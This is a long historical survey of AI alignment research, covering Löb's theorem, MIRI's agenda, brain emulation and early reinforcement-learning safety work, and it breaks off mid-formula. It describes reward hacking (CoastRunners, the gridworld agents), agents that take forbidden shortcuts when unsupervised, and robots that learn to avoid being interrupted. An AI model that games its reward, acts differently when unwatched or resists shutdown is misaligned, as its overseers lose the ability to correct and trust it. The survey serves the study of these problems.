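The logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that a theory can prove the principle □φ → φ for a statement φ only if it can already prove φ. This restriction holds even though anyone who uses a theory assumes that what it proves is true. Löb's argument uses a statement *L* that refers to itself, built so that *T* proves *L* is equivalent to (□*L* → φ), which means "if I am provable, then φ".

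1. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. *T* can check proofs. It can therefore establish that if *L* is provable, so is □*L* → φ, because *L* is equivalent to it.
3. *T* can also establish that if *L* is provable, then □*L* is provable, since it could verify the proof of *L*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if *L* is provable then φ is provable. So *T* proves □*L* → □φ.
5. With the supposition in step 1, *T* proves □*L* → φ.
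6. But □*L* → φ is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
7. *T* can verify that proof, so it proves □*L*. With step 5, it proves φ.

The argument applies to any statement φ. If *T* proved the principle for every statement, it would prove that 0 = 1 and that any rewrite is safe, so the theory would be useless to an agent that fully trusted it in this way.

A₀ can avoid the contradiction by building a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Suppose *T₀* is ordinary arithmetic, *T₁* is *T₀* plus the principle that whatever *T₀* proves is true, *T₂* adds the same principle about *T₁*, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T₁₀₀* can trust a successor that reasons in *T₉₉*, which can trust one that reasons in *T₉₈*. After a hundred generations, the last agent reasons in *T₀* and cannot approve a successor by this method. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, which is a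 drawback for a program meant to improve itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several partial ways around the obstacle, but some of these created new problems. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has the goal that someone presses a button at some time. If it trusts its successor to make sure this happens, it can leave the button alone today. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. An agent therefore needs enough trust to build a successor, but not so much that a whole line of agents can approve a plan that fails.

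How much Löb's theorem matters for AI depends on the kind of agent assumed. Few engineers expected a real AI to act only on formal proofs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their agents as a simple model that would show a difficulty clearly. An agent that gives its successor's conclusions a probability of 99.9 percent has not adopted the principle that provable statements are true, so the theorem does not stop it from trusting the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that probabilistic agents preserve their properties. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. If these results hold, the obstacle came partly from the logical model, although a probabilistic agent still needs good reasons for its confidence.

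### The research agenda of 2014

MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, treated the Löbian obstacle as one of a larger set of problems. MIRI later called the approach agent foundations, meaning mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, choose and change itself.

Part of the agenda concerned reliable reasoning. An agent needs a way to learn about a world that contains it, a rule for choosing actions when other agents can predict its choice, and a way to handle uncertainty about logic. Standard probability theory doesn't help with a question such as "what is the trillionth digit of pi?", because it assumes the reasoner already knows everything that follows from its axioms. A sensible agent without time to calculate the answer would give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. Researchers called the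 problem of how to trust a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out that authors cannot predict what characters smarter than themselves would do.

The agenda also covered errors in the goal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that would accept correction from its makers, which the shutdown-button result had shown to be hard, and methods for an agent to learn human values. These problems applied to several kinds of AI. The work on reasoning depended more on how people would build AI, because a designer can use a theory of good reasoning directly only if the designer chooses how the system reasons.

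In 2015, Soares defended the lack of practical detail by explaining that MIRI looked for what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, as Richard Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026). One such simplification was unlimited computing power. If nobody could write down a safe agent even with an infinitely fast computer, they were missing something other than faster hardware or more training. Yudkowsky made a similar case in 2018 with a dialogue about engineers who want to reach the Moon but lack Newton's mechanics. Although they don't plan to travel by cannonball, they study one that circles the Earth forever, because people who can't explain its path are not ready to aim a rocket.

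The approach produced some respected mathematics. *Logical Induction*, published by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them until no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. It gave a precise answer to a question on the 2014 agenda, but it is far too slow to use and provided no method for making neural networks safe.

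### MIRI's response to deep learning

By 2016 deep learning had become the leading approach to AI. That year MIRI added a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor and colleagues. It addressed the possibility that developers would build powerful systems by extending existing machine learning, and covered problems such as recognising ambiguous training data and limiting a system's effects on the world. MIRI scaled the agenda back in 2017, when several of its authors stopped working on it.

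MIRI then looked for an alternative to deep learning. In a November 2018 update, Soares announced that part of the staff was seeking new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and suited to alignment from the start. These were meant to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers in whichever direction reduces their errors. MIRI hired programmers to test ideas in code. It also decided to keep most new results private by default, partly because a better understanding of intelligence might help others build dangerous systems sooner.

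This plan was consistent with the researchers' view, held since 2008, that neural networks were unsuitable. The success of deep learning had made the problem more urgent but had not made the networks easier to understand. But the plan required a small institute to find a rival to the most productive method in AI before companies with far more money built general AI by training networks. In December 2020 Soares reported limited progress on the new directions and said that senior staff had become more pessimistic about them. By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication first and was seeking an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

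Outsiders can see that MIRI abandoned the attempt, but because of the privacy rule they can't examine most of the work to judge whether the ideas were mistaken or only unfinished.

### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

Former staff and other longtime participants have since argued about whether MIRI planned to build the first general AI itself or expected somebody else to build it. If MIRI planned to build it, its indifference to other laboratories' methods was reasonable, because its own design was the one that had to be safe. Otherwise, it needed results that a laboratory with a different design could use.

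In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) wrote that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". Dai had argued against such a plan since 2004. He thought a small team could not find every hidden flaw in its own design, so the plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to launch the system and reckless if it launched anyway. He added that success would have given a few people enormous power without the world's consent, and that the attempt predictably encouraged others to enter the race.

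The evidence for the early years is good. The institute's original mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Dai also cites a 2013 passage reporting that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or at least "a functional equivalent", creating it. That same year, MIRI changed its stated mission to making the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well, whoever built it.

The period after 2013 is less clear. From about 2015, Yudkowsky wrote about a more limited "task" AI that would perform a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled discussions in the office about using such an AI to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. When she suggested making billions of dollars with AI instead, she was told it had to be something much bigger. She also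 said it was unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, rejected the claim that MIRI's plan was to take over the world with its own AI. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, they wanted to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make important decisions. He thought planning a takeover was morally very different from advising whoever builds a powerful AI to consider one. But he admitted that he knew much less about the years of confidential research, and said the old discussions had persuaded him that building the AI directly had been a serious proposal. Dai removed the words "take over the world" from his post after the exchange.

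The dispute continued in 2026. Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had justified its attempt to build general AI by claiming that nobody could feasibly align systems made by scaling up existing methods. He cited a comment by Dai for this, so his account is not independent evidence. Others questioned whether MIRI still had such a plan by 2016 and asked for a source. Dai relied on the earlier statements, the lack of a clear retraction, and Taylor's report that MIRI had tried to recruit people for a serious push towards general AI.

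On this evidence, MIRI intended to build the AI, or to have a close ally build it, until at least 2013. The 2018 search for a replacement for gradient descent could have been part of a plan to build one or to give a safer method to somebody else. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the older ambition, arguing that a plan full of dangers might still have been better than the alternatives, since any other project that built a superintelligence would also have to choose the AI's values, overlook some flaws and give somebody great power.

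### Agent foundations and trained networks

After MIRI changed its strategy, it remained unclear whether its mathematics could be useful for neural networks. Ngo thinks it could. He wants to use an understanding of intelligence to align networks that other people built without that understanding. He thinks this possibility was overlooked because both MIRI and Paul Christiano, who proposed working directly on scaled-up machine learning, treated such an understanding mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch. Supporters of agent foundations compare the theory they hope for to Newton's mechanics or the theory of evolution, which simply explained subjects that had seemed hopelessly complicated.

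Critics reply that intelligence may have no comparably simple theory, and that the assumptions needed to prove a theorem may exclude whatever makes real systems dangerous. Even some contributors to the field see little connection between its results and current systems. The examples from physics and biology show that simple theories are possible, but they are all successes, so they provide little evidence of how often such searches fail.

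The relevance of the Löbian obstacle depends on how an AI improves. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about present-day research on tiling agents, a reader agreed that the problem matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred work on a system whose learning algorithm stays fixed while its knowledge and skills grow. Neural networks usually fit that description during training, since gradient descent changes the network's weights but not the training procedure.

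A network could still design its successor, and it would then have the old problem of deciding whether to trust it. Demski and colleagues no longer require the successor to prove anything, which brings the theory closer to systems that deal in probabilities. But they study idealised agents that maximise expected utility, so a researcher would have to show that a trained network behaves enough like such an agent before applying their results to it.

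## Brain emulation as the first route, 2008 to 2014

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand intelligence well enough to design it. Whole brain emulation, running a scanned brain as software, would take much less understanding, because its developers would copy a working mind instead of designing one. Some safety researchers hoped emulation would produce general AI that already had human values. They had to ask whether anyone should try to make it arrive before designed AI.

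### Scanning, translation and simulation

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on brain emulation with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a three-step roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and photograph each piece in fine detail. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
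2. **Translation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, traces the cells, finds the synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimates how each part behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts and their connections.
3. **Simulation.** A computer repeatedly updates the state of every part, and exchanges signals with a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. When a brain in state *x(t)* receives input *I*, its next state is *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, where *f* is the rule by which the brain changes, and its output is *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A program simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its rule for changing state also matches *f*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference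 with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a memory of it. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. The hope for safety rested on emulation in this strict sense, since a program that only imitates a kind person's behaviour may stop acting kindly in a new situation.

According to the roadmap, engineers would need to know how the brain's small parts respond to signals, but not why a region is organised as it is. This assumes that detail below some level can be ignored. A program that imitates an old computer has to track its bits but can ignore the currents in its circuits, and the brain may have a similar cut-off. Most workshop participants placed it somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and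 Bostrom acknowledged that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

### Why emulation might come first

Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had given the main reason to expect emulation before designed AI. He compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows a program's language can port it without understanding how the program works. Hanson thought computers might match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to write a program as intelligent as a person. If so, it would be easier to port the program that had already evolved in the brain than to write a new one.

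Hanson, who had worked in AI before he became an economist, later tried to estimate how hard designed AI was. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about a society of emulations, he described asking researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human ability the field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries. The estimate assumes that researchers can judge the distance to something nobody has built and that progress will continue at the same rate.

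Sandberg and Bostrom argued more cautiously that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. They still listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

Mainstream AI researchers did not share this interest in brain emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing respondents to choose several. In the group from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 percent chose emulation, while nobody in the group drawn from the hundred most cited AI authors did.

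### Copies, speed and wages

An accurate emulation of a decent person would care about other people from the start, so its makers would not have to write a goal for it. Safety researchers instead asked what would happen once somebody could copy a person like a computer file.

Hanson's first answer was that competition between copies of emulated workers would drive wages down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that a computer able to run an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year, and that one emulated lawyer would consider life worth living on another $5,000. She has reason to accept new copies of herself as long as each can earn more than $15,000, and as the copies compete for work, the wage falls towards that level. This can happen even if other lawyers find the arrangement appalling, because one willing lawyer can supply all the copies.

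Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, extended the argument to ordinary people, who would no longer earn enough to live on. But an economy that manufactured its workers might double every month or week, so anyone who owned property or shares could live on the returns. He compared humanity to retirees, whom working people could rob and kill but don't. Emulations could run at different speeds, and Hanson expected the fastest to become the bosses.

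Copying could also shift a population away from ordinary human values, because emulations who wanted many copies of themselves would soon outnumber those who didn't. Hanson also warned that a thief who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) also addressed animal emulations. Their moral status is uncertain, and he proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

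In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon presented emulation as a way to gain time for safety work. She did not think a world of emulations would last, because if human researchers could design general AI, emulated ones could do it faster. But they might also design it more carefully. If one country led an arms race by four years and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time to develop safety measures. Their employers could also test a researcher repeatedly from the same saved state, though Salamon recognised that moral objections might rule this out.

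She was least sure that anyone could arrange for emulation to come first. Emulation needs fast computers, brain imaging and models of how neurons work. Progress in any of the three would also help people build AI that borrows from the brain.

### Bostrom and the second transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether people who care about safety should try to hasten emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three supposed advantages and his doubts about each. First, people understand human minds better than artificial ones, but they would know less about a modified emulation, and designers could make an AI easy to understand. Second, emulations would inherit human values, but a copy accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to preserve those values, and humans are often unkind. Third, emulation might make the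 rise of machine intelligence more gradual. That would leave more time to control it, but would also make a world of competing powers more likely, which Bostrom thought bad.

He also worried about what researchers would produce on the way to emulation. AI developers might use partial knowledge of the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. Such a system could be highly capable but lack the values of the people whose brains inspired it. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before an accurate one. He expected the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced either.

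If emulation came first, a second transition, to designed AI, would probably still follow. Bostrom saw reasons to expect this second transition to be safer than it would have been without emulations. The emulations would be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them. The group that led in emulation might also have time to develop AI without much interference. He concluded that emulation probably reduced the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both transitions was unclear.

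Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose designed AI carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a 20 percent risk, and the designed AI that follows carries a 40 percent risk because the emulations help to control it. The chance of getting through both steps is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, so the total risk is 52 percent. This is slightly worse than the 50 percent risk of going straight to designed AI, even though each step is safer on its own.

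If the risk of the later AI step is 35 percent instead of 40, the emulation route becomes the safer one, with a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.65 = 48 percent. With the other numbers fixed, the two routes are equally risky when the risk of that step is 37.5 percent. The choice therefore depends on how much emulations would reduce the risk from the later AI, which nobody knew with anything close to that precision.

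These totals also apply only if a push for emulation produces emulation. If it instead produced neuromorphic AI first one time in six, and that carried a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, even the favourable total of 48 percent would rise to 50 (5/6 × 48 + 1/6 × 60 = 50), and the advantage would disappear. Bostrom therefore thought that promoting emulation made more sense for people who worried little about neuromorphic AI or a second transition and who doubted that humans could solve the control problem themselves.

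In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) were more favourable, and tentatively supported working towards emulation through open research. They thought an early arrival would probably be safer, because slow processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. They thought emulation looked comparatively safe if owners could secure their computers, and that openness would then help. But if thieves could easily steal computing time, emulation was more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse.

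Eckersley and Sandberg's case for emulation fits poorly with Salamon's. Her case required computers fast enough to run emulations through four thousand years of subjective time in four calendar years, but they wanted emulation to arrive while computers were still slow. Supporters therefore could not count on both benefits in full. Open research would also give developers of neuromorphic AI access to every partial result.

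### Emulation after deep learning

Hanson's forecast depended on the assumption that AI would be extremely hard to design because programmers would have to understand intelligence before they could write it. Deep learning weakened that assumption. Training a network, like emulating a brain, produces capable software that its makers don't understand, but it needs no brain scanner. It became hard to believe that emulation could arrive first, so it mattered less whether Bostrom was right about the best order for the two technologies.

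Emulation research did continue on a small scale, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. Since 2008, researchers have completed several connectomes (maps of every neuron and its connections) of adult fruit flies. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording brain activity has proved harder, and no method can yet capture every signal from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Scientists also still can't reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues mention easier alignment as one motive for the field, alongside basic science and medicine.

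Some people still propose emulation as a safer route to powerful AI, or as a way to multiply trusted human researchers during a dangerous period. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) argues that it will come too late for either. The essay estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes currently costs around $100 billion. Swelling the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see the synapses might cut this to about $4 billion. Even a perfect scan would not be enough, because today's brain models mostly leave out how connections change with experience. An emulation based on such models might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

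The same essay estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips. At its middle figure of 20,000, one percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about twenty emulations, far short of Salamon's thousands of years of extra research. If general AI arrived first and helped with the work, the first human emulation would probably still take about another year. The author made these rough estimates with considerable help from a language model, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the plan to work.

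*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presents a stronger version of Bostrom's worry about partial results. It argues that a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem will mainly help people who build AI. Emulation researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with machine learning. The result could then become more capable without becoming more human, which would weaken the reason to expect it to have human values. The article allows that a crash project might make sense if another group had already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms.

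People disagree about how much emulation research would speed up AI. The 2026 essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day. Steven Byrnes expects AI to copy the brain's learning method rather than a particular brain. He agrees with the main argument of the "net harmful" article but makes an exception for connectomes. In the discussion of the article, he argued that connectomes could help researchers find the groups of neurons behind innate drives such as compassion. He thinks developers could build general AI without that knowledge but would need it to make the AI kind.

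## Reinforcement learning from scratch, 2013 to 2019

In 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, presented a neural network that had learned to play several Atari video games. The network received only the screen's pixels and the score. It started with random moves and used reinforcement learning to find which ones earned points. Its developers had not copied a brain or worked out a theory of intelligence. Over the next six years, similar agents mastered much harder games, and many safety researchers came to picture general AI as a reward-seeking agent of this kind.

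### Games as a route to general AI

By 2015 DeepMind's DQN agent had learned to play 49 Atari games with a single algorithm. In March 2016 its Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned entirely by playing against itself and became stronger. OpenAI, founded in 2015, also concentrated on reinforcement learning in its early years. Its Universe platform (2016) let an agent operate games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In 2018 the OpenAI Five agents beat amateur teams at the video game Dota 2.

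RL also seemed to avoid a shortage of data. Many other uses of deep learning needed examples labelled by hand, but an agent in a simulator could generate as much experience as its developers' computing power allowed.

Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, explained in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) how these results had changed his plans. He had written his doctoral thesis on AIXI because in 2012 nobody could tell how general AI would work, and he wanted to study something timeless. DQN and AlphaGo then convinced him that deep RL "was going somewhere". He switched to experiments, partly because the little existing theory implied that RL with neural networks shouldn't really work. He said that most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard was a clearly defined RL problem, except that nobody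 knew what the reward function should be.

Leike thought nobody knew whether deep RL would lead to general AI, and that safety researchers should be conservative and plan for the possibility that it would. This was a weaker claim than predicting that it would, but it justified the same research.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about general AI believed an agent needed a real or simulated body. A team founded by Shane Legg trained agents to control virtual bodies. For a while it developed a huge game-world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another so that their training would repeat parts of evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. As he remembers it, even the few DeepMind researchers who worked on language in 2018 and 2019 trained virtual characters to follow instructions in game-like worlds.

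At OpenAI, Paul Christiano expected RL to use most of the computing power. In 2023 he wrote that in 2018 and 2019 he had mainly pictured systems like AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, or AlphaStar, which played StarCraft. He described the RL as fine-tuning, which starts from a partly trained network, so his picture was not strictly one of RL from scratch. He had worried that RL aimed at distant outcomes would make systems much more capable and also harder to align, but he acknowledged that he had been wrong about how large a part it would play.

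Christiano also checked his forecasts from autumn 2018. He had given a 7.5 percent chance that short-horizon RL would produce transformative AI by 2028, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. Short-horizon RL rewards pieces of work no longer than about 5,000 words, using human feedback or cheap substitutes for it, without waiting for long-term results. He gave another 7.5 percent chance that such training would produce capable enough models by 2028 but that engineering problems would delay their effects by five to ten years. These forecasts are better evidence than his memory, which he expected to be biased, and they show that he took seriously a route without long-horizon RL.

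Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, joined the field in late 2017. He recalls that he saw the problem as writing a utility function for an AI system to maximise, and feared that leaving out even a small part of what people value would be disastrous. He now considers this view clearly wrong. At the time he thought ordinary deep learning generalised too poorly to produce general AI, so deep RL's success was not his reason for picturing general AI as a reward maximiser. OpenAI Five surprised him in June 2018, both because it worked and because its methods were simple, and he spent months working out what to conclude from it. By about mid-2019 he was less worried about omitted values, but he continued some projects based on the older view, partly because he liked to finish things and had a thesis to write.

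Shah's account also shows why papers from the period are imperfect evidence of what their authors expected. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically sound but rejected it because it was motivated by the safety of general AI. Researchers who wanted to publish therefore had a reason to write about household robots and leave out their larger concerns.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

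In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the picture of a reward-seeking agent into a list of research problems. Its six authors, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought discussion of superintelligence often lacked precision, and they wanted problems that people could study with existing methods. They illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot. They noted that some of the problems make sense only for RL, and that others occur elsewhere too but are more complicated in RL.

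Safe exploration is the problem that depends most directly on learning by trial and error. A cleaning robot that learns this way has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Programmers can add a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they cannot list every possible disaster for an agent that runs a power grid. The problem does not arise when a language model is pretrained, because the model reads text and takes no actions.

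The problem of side effects assumes an agent that acts on the world and learns what matters only from its reward. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its way. The designers could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they would also have to think of penalties for damaging the sockets and the walls.

Reward hacking requires a system that optimises a measure, but the system need not be an RL agent. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes software that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks and makes them look more popular still. One proposed defence was to cap the reward, but a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Another was a trip wire, a weakness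 developers leave in the system on purpose to see whether the agent exploits it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cause harm elsewhere.

Scalable oversight is less tied to RL. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and its users don't have time to inspect every decision. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training agents that see their reward in only a small share of episodes, perhaps 10 percent, and must learn to use more easily observed signs of success in the rest. This method belongs to RL, but the problem arises wherever people can't check all of a system's work.

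Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. It can affect systems trained without a reward. A robot that learned to clean factories may use harsh chemicals in an office. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings can be confidently wrong on noisy ones.

### The boat and the grids

The best-known example of reward hacking came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to play it. As Leike told the Future of Life Institute, the agent found a small lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and circled there collecting points without finishing the race.

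Leike compared the boat's behaviour with the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which no human would have played and which helped AlphaGo win. Both surprised the systems' makers, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which its makers wanted, while the boat was rewarded for points, which usually but not always went with racing well. Surprising behaviour therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong, and a rule against it would also have forbidden the 37th move.

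"AI Safety Gridworlds", by Leike and colleagues, includes a small version of the boat race. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile, so the reward doesn't favor completing laps.

The researchers then trained two deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. Each ran for a million steps per grid from 20 random starting points, and they discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In four grids, both agents earned high rewards but scored badly on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The agents moved back and forth in the boat race, took the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent, pushed the box where nobody could move it back, and stood in the bucket that made every tomato look watered.

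The agents also had trouble where the reward was correct. In one grid, they learned to get past a lake of lava, which the researchers then shifted by one cell. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but in the changed grid Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. In another grid, set on an island, both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The agents were given their distance from the water, but neither algorithm was designed to use that information as a safety limit.

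Leike and colleagues expected the first group of failures because they had given the agents no way to learn what the designers intended. The experiment shows that RL agents will find a loophole that random exploration can easily reach. It doesn't show how common such loopholes are in useful tasks, since the researchers put them there deliberately. The CoastRunners case is stronger evidence on that point because nobody designed the game to contain a loophole, but it is only one case.

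The researchers thought fixing faulty rewards should take priority over improving robustness. An agent usually earns more reward as it becomes more robust, so training tends to improve robustness, but an agent with a faulty reward gains nothing by correcting it.

### A price for the vase

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 per step. The path through a vase takes 2 steps and the path around it takes 4. The returns are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot breaks the vase for an extra 0.2.

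Researchers wanted a penalty that would prevent this without being specific to vases, and one idea was to penalise the robot for making parts of the world unreachable. If the room has ten places to stand, it has twenty states, ten with a whole vase and ten with a broken one. Breaking the vase makes half of the states permanently unreachable. Suppose this subtracts β × 0.5 from the robot's return once, where the designers choose β. The way through now returns 0.8 − 0.5β, and the robot goes round when this is less than 0.6, that is, when β is greater than 0.4.

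The same penalty would apply to ruining a socket or scratching a wall. Weld and Etzioni's planner had required someone to write a condition for each kind of harm, which Leike and colleagues considered laborious and brittle.

But designers can also set the penalty too high. If the task is irreversible, like cracking an egg, and has the same reward, length and effect on reachable states as before, the robot earns 0.8 − 0.5β for doing it and 0 for standing still, so it does nothing when β exceeds 1.6. Any β between 0.4 and 1.6 works for both tasks here, but real tasks may not have such a range.

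A simple count of states also produces odd penalties. In a room with two vases, breaking the first removes half of the states and breaking the second removes another quarter. With β at 0.6, the penalty for the first vase is 0.3, which is enough to make the robot take a detour. The penalty for the second is only 0.15, so a robot that had broken one vase by accident would go straight through the other.

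*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) used a more refined measure. It defines how reachable a state *s* is from a state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *s*) = max over π of E[γ^*N*]

Here π is a way of acting, *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *s*, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, one twenty steps away has about 0.12, and one the robot can never reach has 0. Delays therefore lower reachability, as permanent losses do. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes the probability of ever reaching the state, which is the version used in the vase example.

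A further version also gives credit for getting close. It replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the robot has reached *s* with a similarity score e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the robot's current state and *s*. Identical states score 1, and very different ones score almost 0. A robot that puts the vase back a centimetre to the left is then penalized much less than one that smashes it. The designers still have to choose δ, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned that such choices matter. For example, whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change depends on how the room is described.

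The designers also need a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the one the robot produces. If they choose the starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes made by other people. They could instead use the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Leike and colleagues added that the robot might finish its task and then restore what inaction would have produced, for example by relighting a fire it had put out. The stepwise method reduces this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the beginning.

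Another proposal was to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it meant no harm. The available measure, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of control, because the agent can either press it or not. A penalty on empowerment might also lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

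### Learning despite interruptions

An agent that seeks reward may also learn to avoid being interrupted by people. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Its owners prefer it to fetch boxes. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets 0. The reward for going out therefore averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

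In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that would learn its task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which is harder than adding a stop button. They proposed that an interruption temporarily replace the agent's own choice of action, so that the agent would treat the shutdown as its own action rather than a feature of the task. Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI.

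Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Many RL algorithms keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After the agent receives reward *r* and reaches a new state *s′*, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ · max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)
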